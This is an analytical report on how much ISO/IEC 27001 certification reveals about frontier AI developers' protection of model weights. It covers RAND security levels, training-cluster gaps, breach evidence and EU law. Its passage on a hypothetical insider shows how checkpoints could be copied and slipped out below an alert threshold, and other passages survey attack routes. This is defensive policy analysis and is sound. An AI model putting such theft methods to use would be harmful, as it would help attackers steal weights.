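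For every developer in the table, an outsider can't tell whether the weights are in scope without seeing where the company draws the boundary of its ISMS and comparing it with an inventory of every copy of the weights. They would also need to know which systems the product and research teams share. At Alder, the shared accounts system would be useful evidence about the research cluster, but it would not show whether anyone had noticed the former employee's backup.

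Coverage could also differ between models. The weights of a model that customers use today are very likely on systems that support a certified product, so there is a fair chance that the audit covered at least one copy. For a model still in training, the case for coverage depends entirely on shared systems that the developer has not described publicly. A business customer could ask the developer about both models under a confidentiality agreement and might get an answer. A member of the public would have only the scope statement, which does not mention the model in training.

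## How much of a defence against weight theft does certification examine?

Even when a developer's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers its model weights, the audit examines only part of what is needed to protect them from theft. RAND's 2024 study is useful for judging how much the audit examines, because it bases its defences on the ways weights could be stolen. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists. It then listed 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which attackers could use each one, and set out the measures that would probably stop those attackers.

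### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Each of its five security levels describes a system that could probably stop one class and all the weaker ones. To reach a level, a developer also needs every measure from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Handling of the weights | Testing of the defences |
|---|---|---|---|
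| SL1 | Hobbyists, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Limits on access, logs, encryption where practical | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, hardware login keys, monitoring of copies | Compulsory external reviews, rewards for people who report flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard, with approval from more than one person | An elite outside team that also tests what an insider could do |
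| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave | Repeated attempts to extract the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone | A search for flaws that nobody has yet reported |

The biggest change comes at SL3. SL2 does not address insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. From SL3 upwards, a developer has to assume that the attacker already has some access or knows of a flaw that the developer doesn't. RAND therefore asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to achieve with existing technology.

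These levels are informed estimates. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on the top levels ranged from the belief that SL3 is enough against everyone to the belief that no system would seriously hinder the strongest states. Some insisted that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND says its lists are not a compliance standard.

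RAND and ISO approach security differently. At the core of ISO/IEC 27001 is a risk assessment, which usually produces a risk register. In RAND's summary, a risk register is one of about 40 measures that are new at SL3, and most of the others are things to build, restrict or test. RAND says it defined levels because general security frameworks have moved towards letting each organisation set its own requirements, and organisations can then reach "wildly different conceptions" of what robust security needs.

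### Matching the routes to the controls

RAND relates its measures to a framework from NIST, the American standards agency, not to ISO/IEC 27001, so matching its 38 attack routes with the controls in Annex A takes some judgement. Each of RAND's nine categories has at least one relevant control, but the controls leave much unspecified.

| RAND's category (number of routes) | Examples | Closest ISO/IEC 27001 controls | What they leave open |
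|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Attacks on unpatched software, or through unreported flaws | Management of vulnerabilities, protection against malware | How quickly to fix a flaw |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking staff, cracking passwords | Secure authentication, limits on privileged access | Whether staff need hardware keys |
| Undermining the access system (4) | Flaws or backdoors in login and encryption products | Rules on cryptography, supplier security | How deeply to check the products |
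| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Stray copies, wrong settings | Inventory, configuration management, deletion | Whether the inventory lists each checkpoint |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Flaws in machine-learning software, reconstructing a model from its answers | Secure development, monitoring | Any specific defence against reconstruction |
| Difficult access to data or networks (3) | Wiretaps, signals leaking from equipment | Protection of cables, separation of networks | Any limit on leaking signals |
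| Physical access (7) | Planted devices, armed break-in | Entry controls, monitoring of premises | How strong an intruder to plan for |
| Supply chain (3) | Compromised equipment, code or vendors | Security terms in contracts, management of supply-chain risk | Whether to inspect the equipment |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribes, extortion, planted candidates | Background checks, confidentiality agreements, separation of duties | Whether one person can copy the weights alone |

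In most rows, an ISO control exists but doesn't specify how strong the protection must be. For software updates, RAND asks for moderately frequent updates at SL1, frequent ones at SL2 and very frequent ones at SL3. The ISO control requires a company to find out about vulnerabilities, evaluate its exposure and take appropriate measures, so a company that fixes serious flaws within two days and one that allows itself a month could both conform.

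Even a company that installs updates promptly can't install a fix for a flaw that nobody has reported. RAND expects capable attackers to have several such flaws, known as zero-days, at any time. A developer has to contain these attackers after they get in, and Annex A includes controls for that too, such as separating networks. But an auditor can confirm that two networks are separate without establishing whether a state's hackers could cross between them.

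A few routes have no control in Annex A that really fits them. Annex A doesn't mention electromagnetic emanations, the faint signals that equipment gives off and a well-equipped spy can read. It also has no specific defence against reconstructing a model by querying it. RAND also lists "organizational leverage attacks" and recommends vetting investors at SL4, whereas the ISO background checks are for people who work for the company. Auditors will probably not object if a developer adds no controls of its own for these routes, unless its risk assessment called for them.

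Some of these gaps hardly matter to most companies. RAND judged that eight of the 38 routes were probably feasible only for the two strongest classes of attacker. A bank could sensibly ignore those eight, but a developer whose weights a state might want would leave itself open to some of that state's best methods if it did the same.

RAND's other main finding is that strong protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for weak protection against another, because each can be an independent path to the weights. Some paths are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. This finding is harder to reconcile with certification, because a company can pass an audit with a few minor nonconformities as long as its management system works overall. That is a reasonable way to judge management, but a thief needs only one weakness, which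 may be in a control the auditors didn't sample.

### Training clusters

The controls in Annex A are general enough to apply to almost any computer system. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, compared several widely used standards, including ISO/IEC 27001, with the needs of a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. The main finding of its paper, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, was that none of the most commonly used standards had been written for that setting.

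Checkpoints are the clearest case. A training run saves them so it can restart after a failure, but each one is also a portable copy of the model. The foundation found that existing standards don't sufficiently cover who can read checkpoints or whether anyone has altered them. The ISO controls on inventories and access apply to them in principle. But a company that thinks of checkpoints as backups may protect them like backups, and nothing in the wording of the controls would show that this is a mistake.

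The internal network is a less obvious problem. Companies have traditionally put their strongest defences at the network's edge, where they inspect traffic entering and leaving. But most traffic in a training cluster flows between the AI chips, over very fast connections called accelerator fabrics. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, these fabrics lack the usual points for inspecting traffic, and monitoring methods that work in an office network may be unable to keep up. Even when an alarm sounds, the company may hesitate to stop the machines, because every lost hour of computing is expensive.

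Administrators control the cluster through a separate management network. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft published in July (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes one of the network's main components, the baseboard management controller. This small processor on each server lets an administrator restart the machine or change its basic settings remotely, independently of the operating system. Someone who takes over the management network can therefore move from one server to many.

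Firmware, the software built into hardware components, is hard to defend for a similar reason. It runs below the operating system, so it can bypass many ordinary security tools, and malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation. Guo and Tomlinson count attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. ISO's approach to supplier risk relies heavily on contracts, which work best when the customer can bargain. Few companies make specialised AI hardware, which the foundation found weakens buyers' bargaining position.

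The last main gap is protection against emanations. The foundation found that data-centre standards rarely recommend enough of it outside classified facilities. Developers probably need this protection if they are worried about theft by states, but not if they are worried only about criminals.

The existing standards are still useful. The foundation says they are not "wrong or insufficient" for the environments they were designed for, and that many of their controls remain foundational. Even with perfect firmware, a cluster with careless password rules would be easy to steal from. The foundation advises starting from a proven set of controls and adding what training clusters need. In the meantime, it recommends treating checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems and isolating management networks.

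An auditor could check both of these under ISO/IEC 27001 if the developer had adopted them. If it hadn't, the auditor would need to know enough about training clusters to ask why. Timing makes this harder. Guo and Tomlinson note that traditional audits rely on snapshots, whereas AI systems change constantly.

### Controls written for a named attacker

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for RAND's highest security level, bases its controls on a specific attacker. That attacker is an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of anything public. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The March 2026 draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and hardware.

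Its central idea is the weight enclave, an isolated part of a network that is itself cut off from the outside world. Only systems that need direct access to the weights belong inside it.

| Subject | ISO/IEC 27001 | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Data leaving | Measures against leakage from systems with sensitive information | A physical limit on the rate at which data can leave the enclave, with larger transfers only on encrypted physical media |
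| Access to weights | Restrictions that follow the company's own policy | Approval by two people, at least one with the highest internal clearance |
| Software | Procedures for installing it securely | Only tested and signed code in the enclave, and no interactive programming |
| Premises | Secure entry points and continuous monitoring | Interlocking doors, no wireless devices, and never fewer than two authorised people present |

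The limit on outgoing data is meant to prevent theft even if every other defence fails. An expert could calculate how long a thief would need to copy a given model at a given limit, and judge whether that was long enough. This check is possible because the draft names the attacker. Under ISO/IEC 27001, an auditor can only ask whether the limit suits the company's own risk assessment.

The draft also leaves some decisions to the developer, such as which actions need a second person's approval. But the reference attacker stays the same, so a reviewer could reject a choice as too weak even if the company had followed its own policy.

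Thiergart and colleagues are not yet sure whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against a state. If the links can't be secured, developers might have to carry data between sites on physical media, which could rule out training one model across several sites. They thank senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the draft had input from people who would have to implement it, though the acknowledgement does not imply endorsement.

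### An insider copies a checkpoint

Suppose Alder, the imaginary developer with 5,000 staff, includes its research cluster in the scope of its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. A researcher who helps train its next model decides to take a copy of it to a competitor.

The researcher already has access to the cluster and doesn't need to break in. The auditors may well have included this person in their sample. They would have looked for a background check and a record of a manager approving the access, and found both. Neither document could show what the researcher would decide to do two years later.

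The researcher next needs a checkpoint. There are many, because a training run has to be able to restart after hardware fails, which Guo and Tomlinson say happens daily and sometimes hourly in large AI data centres. The auditors would have asked whether Alder's inventory included checkpoints and whether somebody was responsible for them. A single entry for all of them, with the head of infrastructure as owner, would probably have been enough. The auditors would probably not have counted the files or compared them with the inventory.

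Copying the checkpoint to another folder in the cluster looks like ordinary work because researchers do it to run experiments. The auditors would have checked that Alder keeps logs and that somebody reviews them, and they might have seen a log entry much like this one. At SL3, the researcher would have had access to the weights only through software designed to make copying difficult, but Annex A does not require such software.

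The hardest part of stealing a model is getting the copy out of the building, and the outcome depends on how much data the thief can send out each day. Alder's alert triggers at 500 gigabytes a day, so a thief who stayed just below that could take a five-terabyte model in under two weeks. To make the same theft take a year, Alder would need to stop anyone from sending out more than about 14 gigabytes a day. Its auditors would have confirmed that the alert worked at 500 gigabytes, but the standard gives no figure they could have compared that threshold with.

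The researcher then resigns. Alder closes the account the same afternoon, as its policy requires, and the auditors may later pick this case as evidence that the process for leavers works well.

Alder could have passed every one of these checks honestly, and its management system might also have stopped the theft. A regular review could have removed the researcher's access after a change of project, or a deletion rule could have left fewer checkpoints to take. The researcher might have decided against the theft, knowing that someone reads the logs. These measures would help, but mainly against an insider who was careless, impulsive or easily deterred.

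### What developers claim

Some developers publish more about weight security in their safety policies than their certificates could show. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten notable controls, including limits on the rate at which data can leave sensitive systems, approval by a second employee for access to weights, hardware login keys, and a rule that only approved software can run on employees' devices. Anthropic seems to treat the standards as a starting point, since it says that it has tried to "broadly align" its programme with ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and SOC 2, and that it has extended these to cover risks specific to model weights.

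According to the same report, the programme is meant to stop most non-state attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic defines these insiders as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. Alder's researcher would be one of them. Although Anthropic had several controls much stronger than anything Annex A requires, it did not claim that they would stop this kind of theft.

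This is the company's own account, but it is unusually useful because it identifies who might still succeed. Later documents also disclose gaps. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the next report, the company's offline monitoring still did not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive clusters.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 once models can replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI. But the company does not commit to SL4 on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

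Anthropic's plans for stronger isolation have changed several times in 2026. In May, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By 19 October it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security, though it had not prioritised equally strong physical protection, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It aims to complete most of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027. The company says it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future attackers.

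OpenAI's public commitments are less specific. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from around spring 2026, quotes a passage from the company's Preparedness Framework that requires additional security during development for models with "Critical" capabilities, even if OpenAI never releases them. But according to the essay, the details of those measures, and when they would apply, are vague or missing.

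Most other developers' policies are even vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies against 65 criteria for how they identify, assess and reduce risks of every kind. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. According to the review, companies tend to promise to develop protections instead of specifying them in advance. The scores measure written commitments, so a company with a poor score could have excellent security that it does not describe.

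### What outside experts estimate

Few outsiders have assigned a RAND security level to the industry's defences, and those who have give little evidence. In a talk in May 2025, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the group behind the draft SL5 standard, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. Thiergart stressed that this was a personal estimate and that no company had stated its level publicly. Thiergart's close contact with the companies makes the estimate worth taking seriously, but it is now 18 months old.

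*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 but cites no source for the figure. It examines some of Anthropic's published controls. The rule about approved software meets one of RAND's requirements for SL4, but the limit on outgoing data falls short because Anthropic enforces it through the network rather than in hardware. Two of Anthropic's other controls appear lower on RAND's scale, with hardware login keys at SL2 and approval by a second person at SL3.

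A few strong controls do not put a company at SL4, because each RAND level also requires all the measures in the levels below it. A list of ten notable controls can't show whether those other measures are in place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about the protection of research know-how, are more cautious and say only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels.

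Based on these estimates, a reasonable guess is that a typical frontier developer is somewhere between SL2 and SL3. The estimates can't be used to rank companies, and they could all be wrong in the same direction because the experts rely largely on what companies choose to tell them.

### Which attackers a certificate covers

An accredited ISO/IEC 27001 certificate whose scope includes the model weights is fairly good evidence that a developer is protected against the weakest attackers. Most of RAND's measures for SL1, such as access limits, logs, staff training and software updates, have close equivalents in Annex A. A company could leave some of them out and still conform, but a large developer would struggle to justify that to an auditor.

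The certificate is weaker evidence of protection against professional hackers who are not trying especially hard. SL2, the security level meant to stop them, requires hardware keys, weights that never leave the servers, and external testing, and a company can be certified without any of these. An auditor might well find these measures in place, but the certificate would not list them.

Certification provides little evidence that a developer could stop insiders or crime syndicates from stealing its model weights. A certified developer is more likely to screen its staff, review their access and keep logs, all of which help, but certification does not show that these measures would stop one determined employee or a skilled criminal group. It provides almost no evidence of protection against state attackers, because a developer can list them in its risk register, accept the risk and still conform.

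An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate alone does not support even the first of these conclusions, since none of its 38 controls mentions security.

Weaker attackers may also be gaining abilities that only stronger ones used to have. RAND based its estimates on what each class of attacker could do in 2024, and warned that this might change. AI now helps attackers find and exploit flaws much faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a flaw and having a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to ten hours in 2026. If a small criminal group can now do what once took a large one, defences that were adequate at the last audit may stop fewer attackers by the next, even if the developer has changed nothing.

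A certificate's usefulness therefore depends on what the reader already believes about the company. For an unknown start-up, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is informative, because many young companies lack even basic security. Experts already put most frontier developers at SL2 or above, so a certificate that mainly supports SL1 gives little reason to revise that estimate. A published statement of which attackers the developer expects to stop would be more informative.

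## Are certified organisations breached less often?

There is no good direct evidence that organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates suffer fewer breaches than those without. According to *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, 2026), most empirical research on the standard is about why companies adopt it and what obstacles they face. A few studies measure results, but mostly share prices or profits.

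The existing evidence falls well short of a convincing study, though some of it is informative. Such a study would follow similar companies with and without certificates for several years, count every breach, and record whether each one affected a system inside the certificate's scope.

### Lists of large breaches

One simple approach is to check which victims of well-known breaches had certificates. PECB, a company with an interest in selling certification, did this in *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015*. The result is weak evidence that certified companies are breached less often, because only about 24,000 companies worldwide held a certificate in 2014, by PECB's own figures.

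Suppose 5% of the companies big enough to appear on such a list were certified, and certification made no difference to their security. A list of 20 breaches would still include no certified company about 36% of the time, by chance.

In a student thesis, Pandey compared certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. Pandey concluded that the ISO controls on access, operations and suppliers were the most relevant to preventing breaches. That may be right, but because the sample includes only breaches, it can't show how many certified organisations avoided one.

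### Share prices and profits

Researchers have more often studied how investors react when a company announces its certificate. They compare the share price after the announcement with the price they would have expected from overall market movements. If investors thought certification made an expensive breach less likely, the price should rise. Özmen and colleagues summarise three such studies, by Tejay and Shoraka, Hsu and colleagues, and Deane and colleagues. *Information security and value creation* (Podrecca, Culot and colleagues, 2022) looks at companies' financial performance instead.

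| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tejay and Shoraka (2011) | 32 US companies | No significant reaction |
| Hsu and colleagues (2016) | 25 companies in Europe and the United States | No evidence of a benefit |
| Deane and colleagues (2019) | 111 announcements | A positive reaction |
| Podrecca and colleagues (2022) | 143 US-listed companies | Higher profitability and labour productivity, and partly better sales |

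With samples this small and results this mixed, it is hard to say even whether investors care.

Even a clear finding about financial performance would tell us little about breaches. A certified company might sell more because its customers insist on a certificate, whether or not it is harder to hack. *The Impact of ISO 27001 Certification on Firm Performance*, a thesis that found no financial benefit, suggests that investors may be unimpressed because most certificates cover only part of the organisation.

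Two studies come closer to the subject by looking at how investors respond to a breach, though neither can show whether certification makes one less likely. *An Empirical Investigation of the Economic Value of Information Security Management System* (2011) found that investors reacted in much the same way to breaches at certified and uncertified companies. Garg and colleagues (2025), whose work Özmen and colleagues also summarise, found that certification signalled good governance but did not entirely prevent share price crashes.

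### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

The most encouraging figures come from Cyber Essentials, a separate British certification scheme that requires five specific types of technical control. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body verifies its answers. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing of a sample of the organisation's systems.

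Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the British government commissioned, cites insurance data from 2022 in which organisations with Cyber Essentials made 80% fewer claims than those with the same policy but no certificate. In October 2024, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, put the difference at 92% in a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*. Clark said that the government could now "prove" that the scheme improves security, but did not say how many policies or claims the figure was based on.

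These differences are large. If 10 in every 1,000 uncertified policyholders made a claim in a year, an 80% reduction would mean that two in every 1,000 certified policyholders did. The Cyber Essentials controls could plausibly produce a reduction by addressing common vulnerabilities. According to Pye Tait Consulting, Such and colleagues examined 20 small and medium-sized businesses and found 137 vulnerabilities that affected at least one of them. The controls fully dealt with 69% of these and partly dealt with another 29%.

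But the comparison can't separate the scheme's effect from existing differences between organisations that join and those that don't. Organisations that had used Cyber Essentials rated their worry about a successful attack at 5.8 out of 10 on average, against 3.7 for those that had never been certified. The users also thought they would very probably have adopted the controls anyway. Pye Tait Consulting warns that they may have been overconfident, but if they were right, much of the difference in claims would have existed without the certificate.

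The result is also hard to apply to frontier developers and ISO/IEC 27001. Cyber Essentials includes free insurance only for organisations that certify the whole organisation and have a turnover below £20 million. If the claims data come from that policy, they describe small organisations with nothing left out of scope. According to the *Cyber Essentials brochure* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the scheme is designed around an attacker who works over the internet with publicly known tools. A state or an insider trying to steal model weights would not be limited to those methods.

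The figures suggest that a certificate can be informative when all its holders have the same basic protections. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't guarantee this, because each company chooses its own controls.

### Who chooses to certify

Careful companies may be more likely to seek certification, which makes it hard to tell whether certification itself prevents breaches. This self-selection matters less to an outsider who only wants to know whether a company is secure, because a certificate would still be evidence of care even if the audit changed nothing.

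Selection can also work the other way. Benjamin Edelman, an economist, found that websites with a privacy seal were less trustworthy than those without. This is an example of adverse selection. The sites that most need to look trustworthy gain the most from a seal, so they will be especially keen to get one if it is easy to obtain.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is harder to obtain than a badge for a website. Özmen and colleagues cite estimates that certification takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000. This should deter at least small companies that want a certificate only for show. But the cost would hardly matter to a frontier developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model, whether its security was good or bad.

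A company may also improve its security and apply for a certificate because it has just had a breach. A researcher who counted that earlier breach as one at a certified company would make certification look useless or even harmful.

### What audits of American companies missed

Audits of financial controls are better documented than ISO certification audits and give some idea of what to expect. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires listed companies to have outside auditors assess their internal controls over financial reporting. Westland (2018), in *The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches*, compared these assessments with 213 breaches at 184 listed companies between 2005 and 2015.

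The audits contained some information. In Westland's model, an adverse opinion from the auditors went with about 8.5% more breaches. But the results varied greatly by type of breach:

| Type of breach | What the auditors had concluded |
|---|---|
| Payment card fraud | Controls ineffective in every case |
| Insiders | Controls ineffective in about a third of cases |
| Lost or stolen portable devices | Controls effective in 88% of cases |
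| Hacking and malware | Poor at identifying the weaknesses |

The first row is based on very few cases, since only 12 of the 388 breaches in Westland's full list were payment card fraud. The rows on insiders and hacking are more relevant to weight theft, and they are not reassuring. These auditors were examining financial controls, so an ISO/IEC 27001 audit might well do better. But Sarbanes-Oxley auditors publish their adverse opinions, whereas a company that fails an ISO audit just doesn't get a certificate.

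Adverse opinions also fell from 16.9% of the total in 2004 to about 2% by 2009. Westland offers two explanations that outsiders cannot distinguish: companies improved their controls, or they became better at convincing auditors.

All such research also depends on breaches being detected and disclosed. Westland cites industry estimates that companies publicly report only 3% to 30% of breaches, and notes that the best state hackers may never be detected. This could bias a comparison in either direction. Certified companies may discover more of their breaches because they keep better logs, or disclose fewer because they have more reputation to protect. Weight theft would be especially easy to miss, because the developer still has its own working copy.

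### Breaches at certified companies in South Korea

South Korea has, unusually, published the number of certified companies that have had a breach. The country modelled its ISMS-P certificate on ISO/IEC 27001 and a companion standard, and added requirements on personal data. According to Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines?*, 263 companies had obtained the certificate by December 2025. Of these, 27 (about 10%) had suffered data breaches of varying size, and none had lost its certificate.

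This shows that breaches at certified companies are not isolated events, but without a matching figure for uncertified companies, it doesn't show that certification fails. Large holders of personal data are also more attractive targets, and they may be more likely to certify.

Individual cases are more revealing, because they show whether the certificate covered the system that the hackers reached.

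SK Telecom, a mobile operator, exposed the data of more than 23 million users. MLex (2025) reports that the privacy regulator fined the company 134.8 billion won (about $97 million) after finding that it had stored authentication keys in plain text and neglected security updates. SK Telecom's certificate covered customer services such as its membership scheme. The regulator told the company to get the affected telecom networks certified as well, which suggests that the certificate had not covered them.

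KT, a rival operator, had a similar gap. Its certificate covered some of its IT services but not its telecom network. Hackers copied the credentials of lost femtocells, small devices that KT installs in homes and businesses to improve mobile coverage. PIPC (2026), the regulator's account of the case, says the hackers had access to KT's internal network for nearly a year. They obtained data on 16,647 subscribers and made fraudulent payments from 368 of them.

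A breach at the online retailer Coupang affected 33.7 million customers. The company's certificate covered the whole of "Coupang services", so a narrow scope can't easily explain the breach. This makes Coupang a harder case for defenders of certification, although the breach alone doesn't show which requirement, if any, the company had failed to meet.

KT also shows how a breach can stay out of the statistics. In March 2024 it learned that malware had infected some of its servers, but didn't report it. A year later, while investigators were checking whether KT had been infected, it deleted logs from ten servers. PIPC eventually counted 38 infected servers that handled personal data, but couldn't establish what the hackers had done on them because the relevant logs were missing. The servers were in KT's IT service network, so unlike the femtocells, they may have been within the scope of its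 certification.

In April 2026, the South Korean government announced an overhaul of its ISMS/ISMS-P certification scheme. Shin & Kim's *South Korea to Overhaul ISMS/ISMS-P Certification Framework* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the overhaul as an attempt to close the gap between "paper compliance and actual security". Assessors will carry out penetration tests and watch live demonstrations of controls.

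The government also plans to withdraw certificates after the worst breaches, which in principle include any that harms more than 10 million people, according to Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*. This may give companies a stronger reason to protect their data, but it will complicate future research, because removing breached companies will leave the certified group with a better record even if certification prevents no breaches.

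### Incidents at AI developers

*Closing the AI Security Gap* lists four publicly known incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. The list ends in spring 2026 and is probably incomplete.

| Incident | Certificates at the time | Was the system in scope? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: a hacker reportedly got into its internal messaging system and obtained information about its technology | Unclear | Unclear; the scope OpenAI publishes today lists products, not internal messaging |
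| Anthropic, March 2026: a wrongly configured content management system revealed information about its Mythos Preview model | ISO/IEC 42001 and probably ISO/IEC 27001 | Unclear; Anthropic doesn't publish its scopes |
| Anthropic, March 2026: it accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application | The same | Unclear |
| Anthropic, April 2026: unauthorised users reportedly reached Mythos Preview through access given to a contractor | The same | Unclear |

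As described, none of these incidents involved copying model weights. The April case comes closest, because outsiders used a model that Anthropic had released to only a few organisations. But Anthropic could still cut off their access, which it couldn't do if they had a copy of the weights.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the incidents at Anthropic demonstrate a "low baseline security posture". Two of them look like simple configuration or publishing mistakes, which a working ISMS should make less common. But a company can protect its weights much better than its website. Three incidents at one company also can't show whether certified developers do better or worse than uncertified ones, especially since the public learns about only some of any developer's incidents.

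### What a certificate can tell us when almost everyone has one

Even without good data on breaches, we know that a certificate is evidence of strong security only if certificates are more common among companies with strong security than among those with weak security. The likelihood ratio is the share of strong-security companies that are certified divided by the share of weak-security companies that are. If the ratio is 1, a certificate is no evidence either way. The further the ratio is above 1, the better the evidence of strong security.

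The percentages in the following examples are invented, except for one from Finland. Suppose that 30% of companies in an industry have strong security, and that 60% of the strong companies and 20% of the weak ones hold a certificate. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 20 = 3. For a certified company, we multiply the odds of strong security by this ratio, which changes them from 30:70 to 90:70. The certificate is therefore useful evidence, because it raises the chance that a company has strong security from 30% to about 56%.

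In this industry, 32% of companies would be certified. Özmen and colleagues found a similar share in Finland, where 35 of the 97 information and communications companies they studied (36%) held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

Poor audits would make all certificates less informative, including those from honest audits. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for auditors' contracts to stop AI companies from "shopping for favorable auditors". If lenient or sham audits let 40% of the weak companies obtain certificates instead of 20%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.5, and a certified company would have only a 39% chance of being strong.

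Among leading AI developers, nearly everyone has a certificate, so even perfectly honest audits can't help much. Imagine 1,000 developers, of which 300 are strong. This time, 98% of the strong developers and 90% of the weak ones are certified:

| | Strong | Weak | Chance that a developer in this row is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 294 | 630 | 32% |
| Not certified | 6 | 70 | 8% |
| All developers | 300 | 700 | 30% |

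The likelihood ratio is now 98 ÷ 90, or about 1.09. Learning that a developer is certified raises the chance that it is strong from 30% to 32%, too small a change to matter to anyone worried about weight theft. Changing the other invented numbers wouldn't make the certificate much more informative, because the ratio can't exceed 100 ÷ 90, or about 1.11, as long as 90% of weak developers hold one.

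The absence of a certificate is potentially much more informative than its presence. In this example, it lowers the chance that a developer is strong from 30% to 8%. But that figure depends heavily on the few strong developers that choose not to certify. If 95% of strong developers were certified instead of 98%, an uncertified developer would have an 18% chance of being strong. If strong and weak developers were equally likely to go without a certificate, the chance would stay at 30%.

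A developer with no public certificate may still hold one that it discloses only to customers. xAI has no public certificate, which is a reason to ask about its security but only weak evidence that its security is poor.

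## What legal weight does a certificate carry?

A certificate can matter legally even if it is weak evidence that a developer could resist theft. A buyer may refuse to sign a contract without one, and a company that is sued may offer one as evidence that it was careful. Whether a certificate can also prove that a developer has met a legal duty to protect its model weights depends on the law that creates the duty.

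| Use of the certificate | Example | Does the certificate settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of reasonable care | The victim of an attack with a stolen model sues the model's developer | No, the court weighs it with the other evidence |
| Condition of sale | A hospital buys software only from certified suppliers | Yes, if the standard, scope and dates match the contract |
| Proof that a developer has met a security duty | A regulator checks whether a developer protects its weights as the law requires | Only if the law gives certificates that effect |

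The main AI laws in the European Union, California and New York do not give an ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that effect.

### Presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act comes closest to treating conformity with a standard as proof. Under Article 40, if an AI model or a high-risk AI system conforms to a harmonised standard, the authorities must presume that it meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. An authority that disagrees has to show why the presumption is wrong.

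A harmonised standard is one that a recognised European standards body writes or adopts at the European Commission's request to support a particular EU law. The presumption takes effect only when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, so the Commission can first check whether the standard adequately covers the law's requirements.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not create a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. ISO and IEC wrote the standard for organisations worldwide, before the Act became law. European bodies often adopt international standards and could in principle adopt this one, but the presumption would then come from the Commission's decision to cite it. The standard also differs from the Act in what it covers. The Act sets requirements for AI systems and models, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI work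 and lets the company choose its own objectives, so a company could conform fully to the standard and still sell a system that falls short of the Act.

Even a certificate for a harmonised standard would only be evidence of conformity, and only with the requirements that the standard covered.

### The Code of Practice on protecting weights

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. Until a harmonised standard covers this duty, developers can rely on the EU's Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. They can also demonstrate compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's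 security chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules.

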